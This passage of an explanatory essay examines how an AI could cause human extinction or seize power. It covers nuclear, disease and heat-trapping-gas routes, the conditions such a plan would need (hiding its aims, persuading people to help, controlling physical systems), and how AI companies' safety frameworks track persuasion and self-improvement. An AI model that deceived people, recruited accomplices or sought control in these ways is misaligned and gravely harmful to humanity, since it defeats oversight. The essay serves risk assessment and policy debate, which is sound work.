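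Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone. Disease was more worrying, but a germ that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand would be enough to revive the species. To get below 4,000 survivors, an AI would have to kill all but about one person in two million. The team thought a combination of germs could probably come close to this, but the AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone either, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

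A team that expected to find no route found two that it couldn't rule out. This is better evidence than a scenario written by someone who already believes in the danger, because the team had no reason to exaggerate what the AI could do. The team didn't estimate how likely either route was, though, and Vermeer stresses that both would be immensely hard to carry out.

The team also concluded that for any such plan to work, the AI would have to aim to cause extinction, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running once there were no people to maintain it. Sable waits for robots because of the last requirement. All three routes share these four requirements, so if an AI would probably fail at one of them, adding similar routes to the forecast doesn't make extinction likely.

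However, an AI could win without killing everyone. One that controlled the world's nuclear weapons might get its way by threatening to use them, and one that kept people alive to run its power stations wouldn't need to survive without them. The team also considered only dangers that people already understand, so its doubts about nuclear winter don't apply to a weapon nobody has invented.

Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the gases and watching for new diseases. These measures would be worthwhile even if no AI ever attacked anyone, which is a great advantage when the scenario is uncertain.

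#### What the AI companies watch for

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, in which they list dangerous abilities and say what they will do when a model reaches a set level of each. These frameworks are the clearest record of which routes to an AI gaining the upper hand the companies take seriously.

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion, hacking, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act independently. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion and kept biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself as its three main categories. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them. In September 2025 Google DeepMind, whose framework already covered weapons, hacking and AI research, added harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change people's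 beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's framework concentrates on weapons and on AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI's reasoning makes sense for a customer who uses a chatbot to run a dishonest election campaign, since the company can ban the customer. It doesn't work for an AI that is itself looking for accomplices, because rules for customers don't bind it. OpenAI's decision looks worse since the 2026 experiments in which AI out-persuaded professional canvassers. Google DeepMind's category also describes manipulation mainly as something people might misuse, so neither company's list clearly covers an AI that gains power by persuading people.

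Some models have already reached the levels set for particular routes. AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI raised its biological rating to "High" and that Anthropic moved to its third level of safeguards. Anthropic's line for self-improvement is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models had not reached the line, but METR's estimate for October puts them close to it. The Random Archivist reports in *2027* that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement in November.

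Self-improvement differs from the other entries because it doesn't give an AI control of anything, but could make it better at hacking, weapons and persuasion all at once. Watching for it helps a company guard against several routes to control, including ones nobody has named. Protecting a model from theft and monitoring what it does inside the company also help, because an AI that can't act unobserved has trouble starting any of the routes. The weak point of such lists is their entries for specific routes, since a model could score low on all of them and still win by a route that isn't listed.

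#### Deciding whether to build it

A government deciding whether anybody should build such an AI needs much less detail than the people who defend a power grid. If the two routes again have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, and there is a one in four chance that the AI would try to seize power, the risk is between 10 and 18 per cent, depending on how the routes are related. A government that would accept no more than 5 per cent can refuse without knowing what the routes are or how they are related. A government that would accept 15 per cent has to find out how they are related.

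Vermeer accepts that extinction is possible but opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about the benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt it. They disagree with him about how likely disaster is and about how much risk of disaster is acceptable in return for the benefits. A more detailed scenario wouldn't settle the second disagreement.
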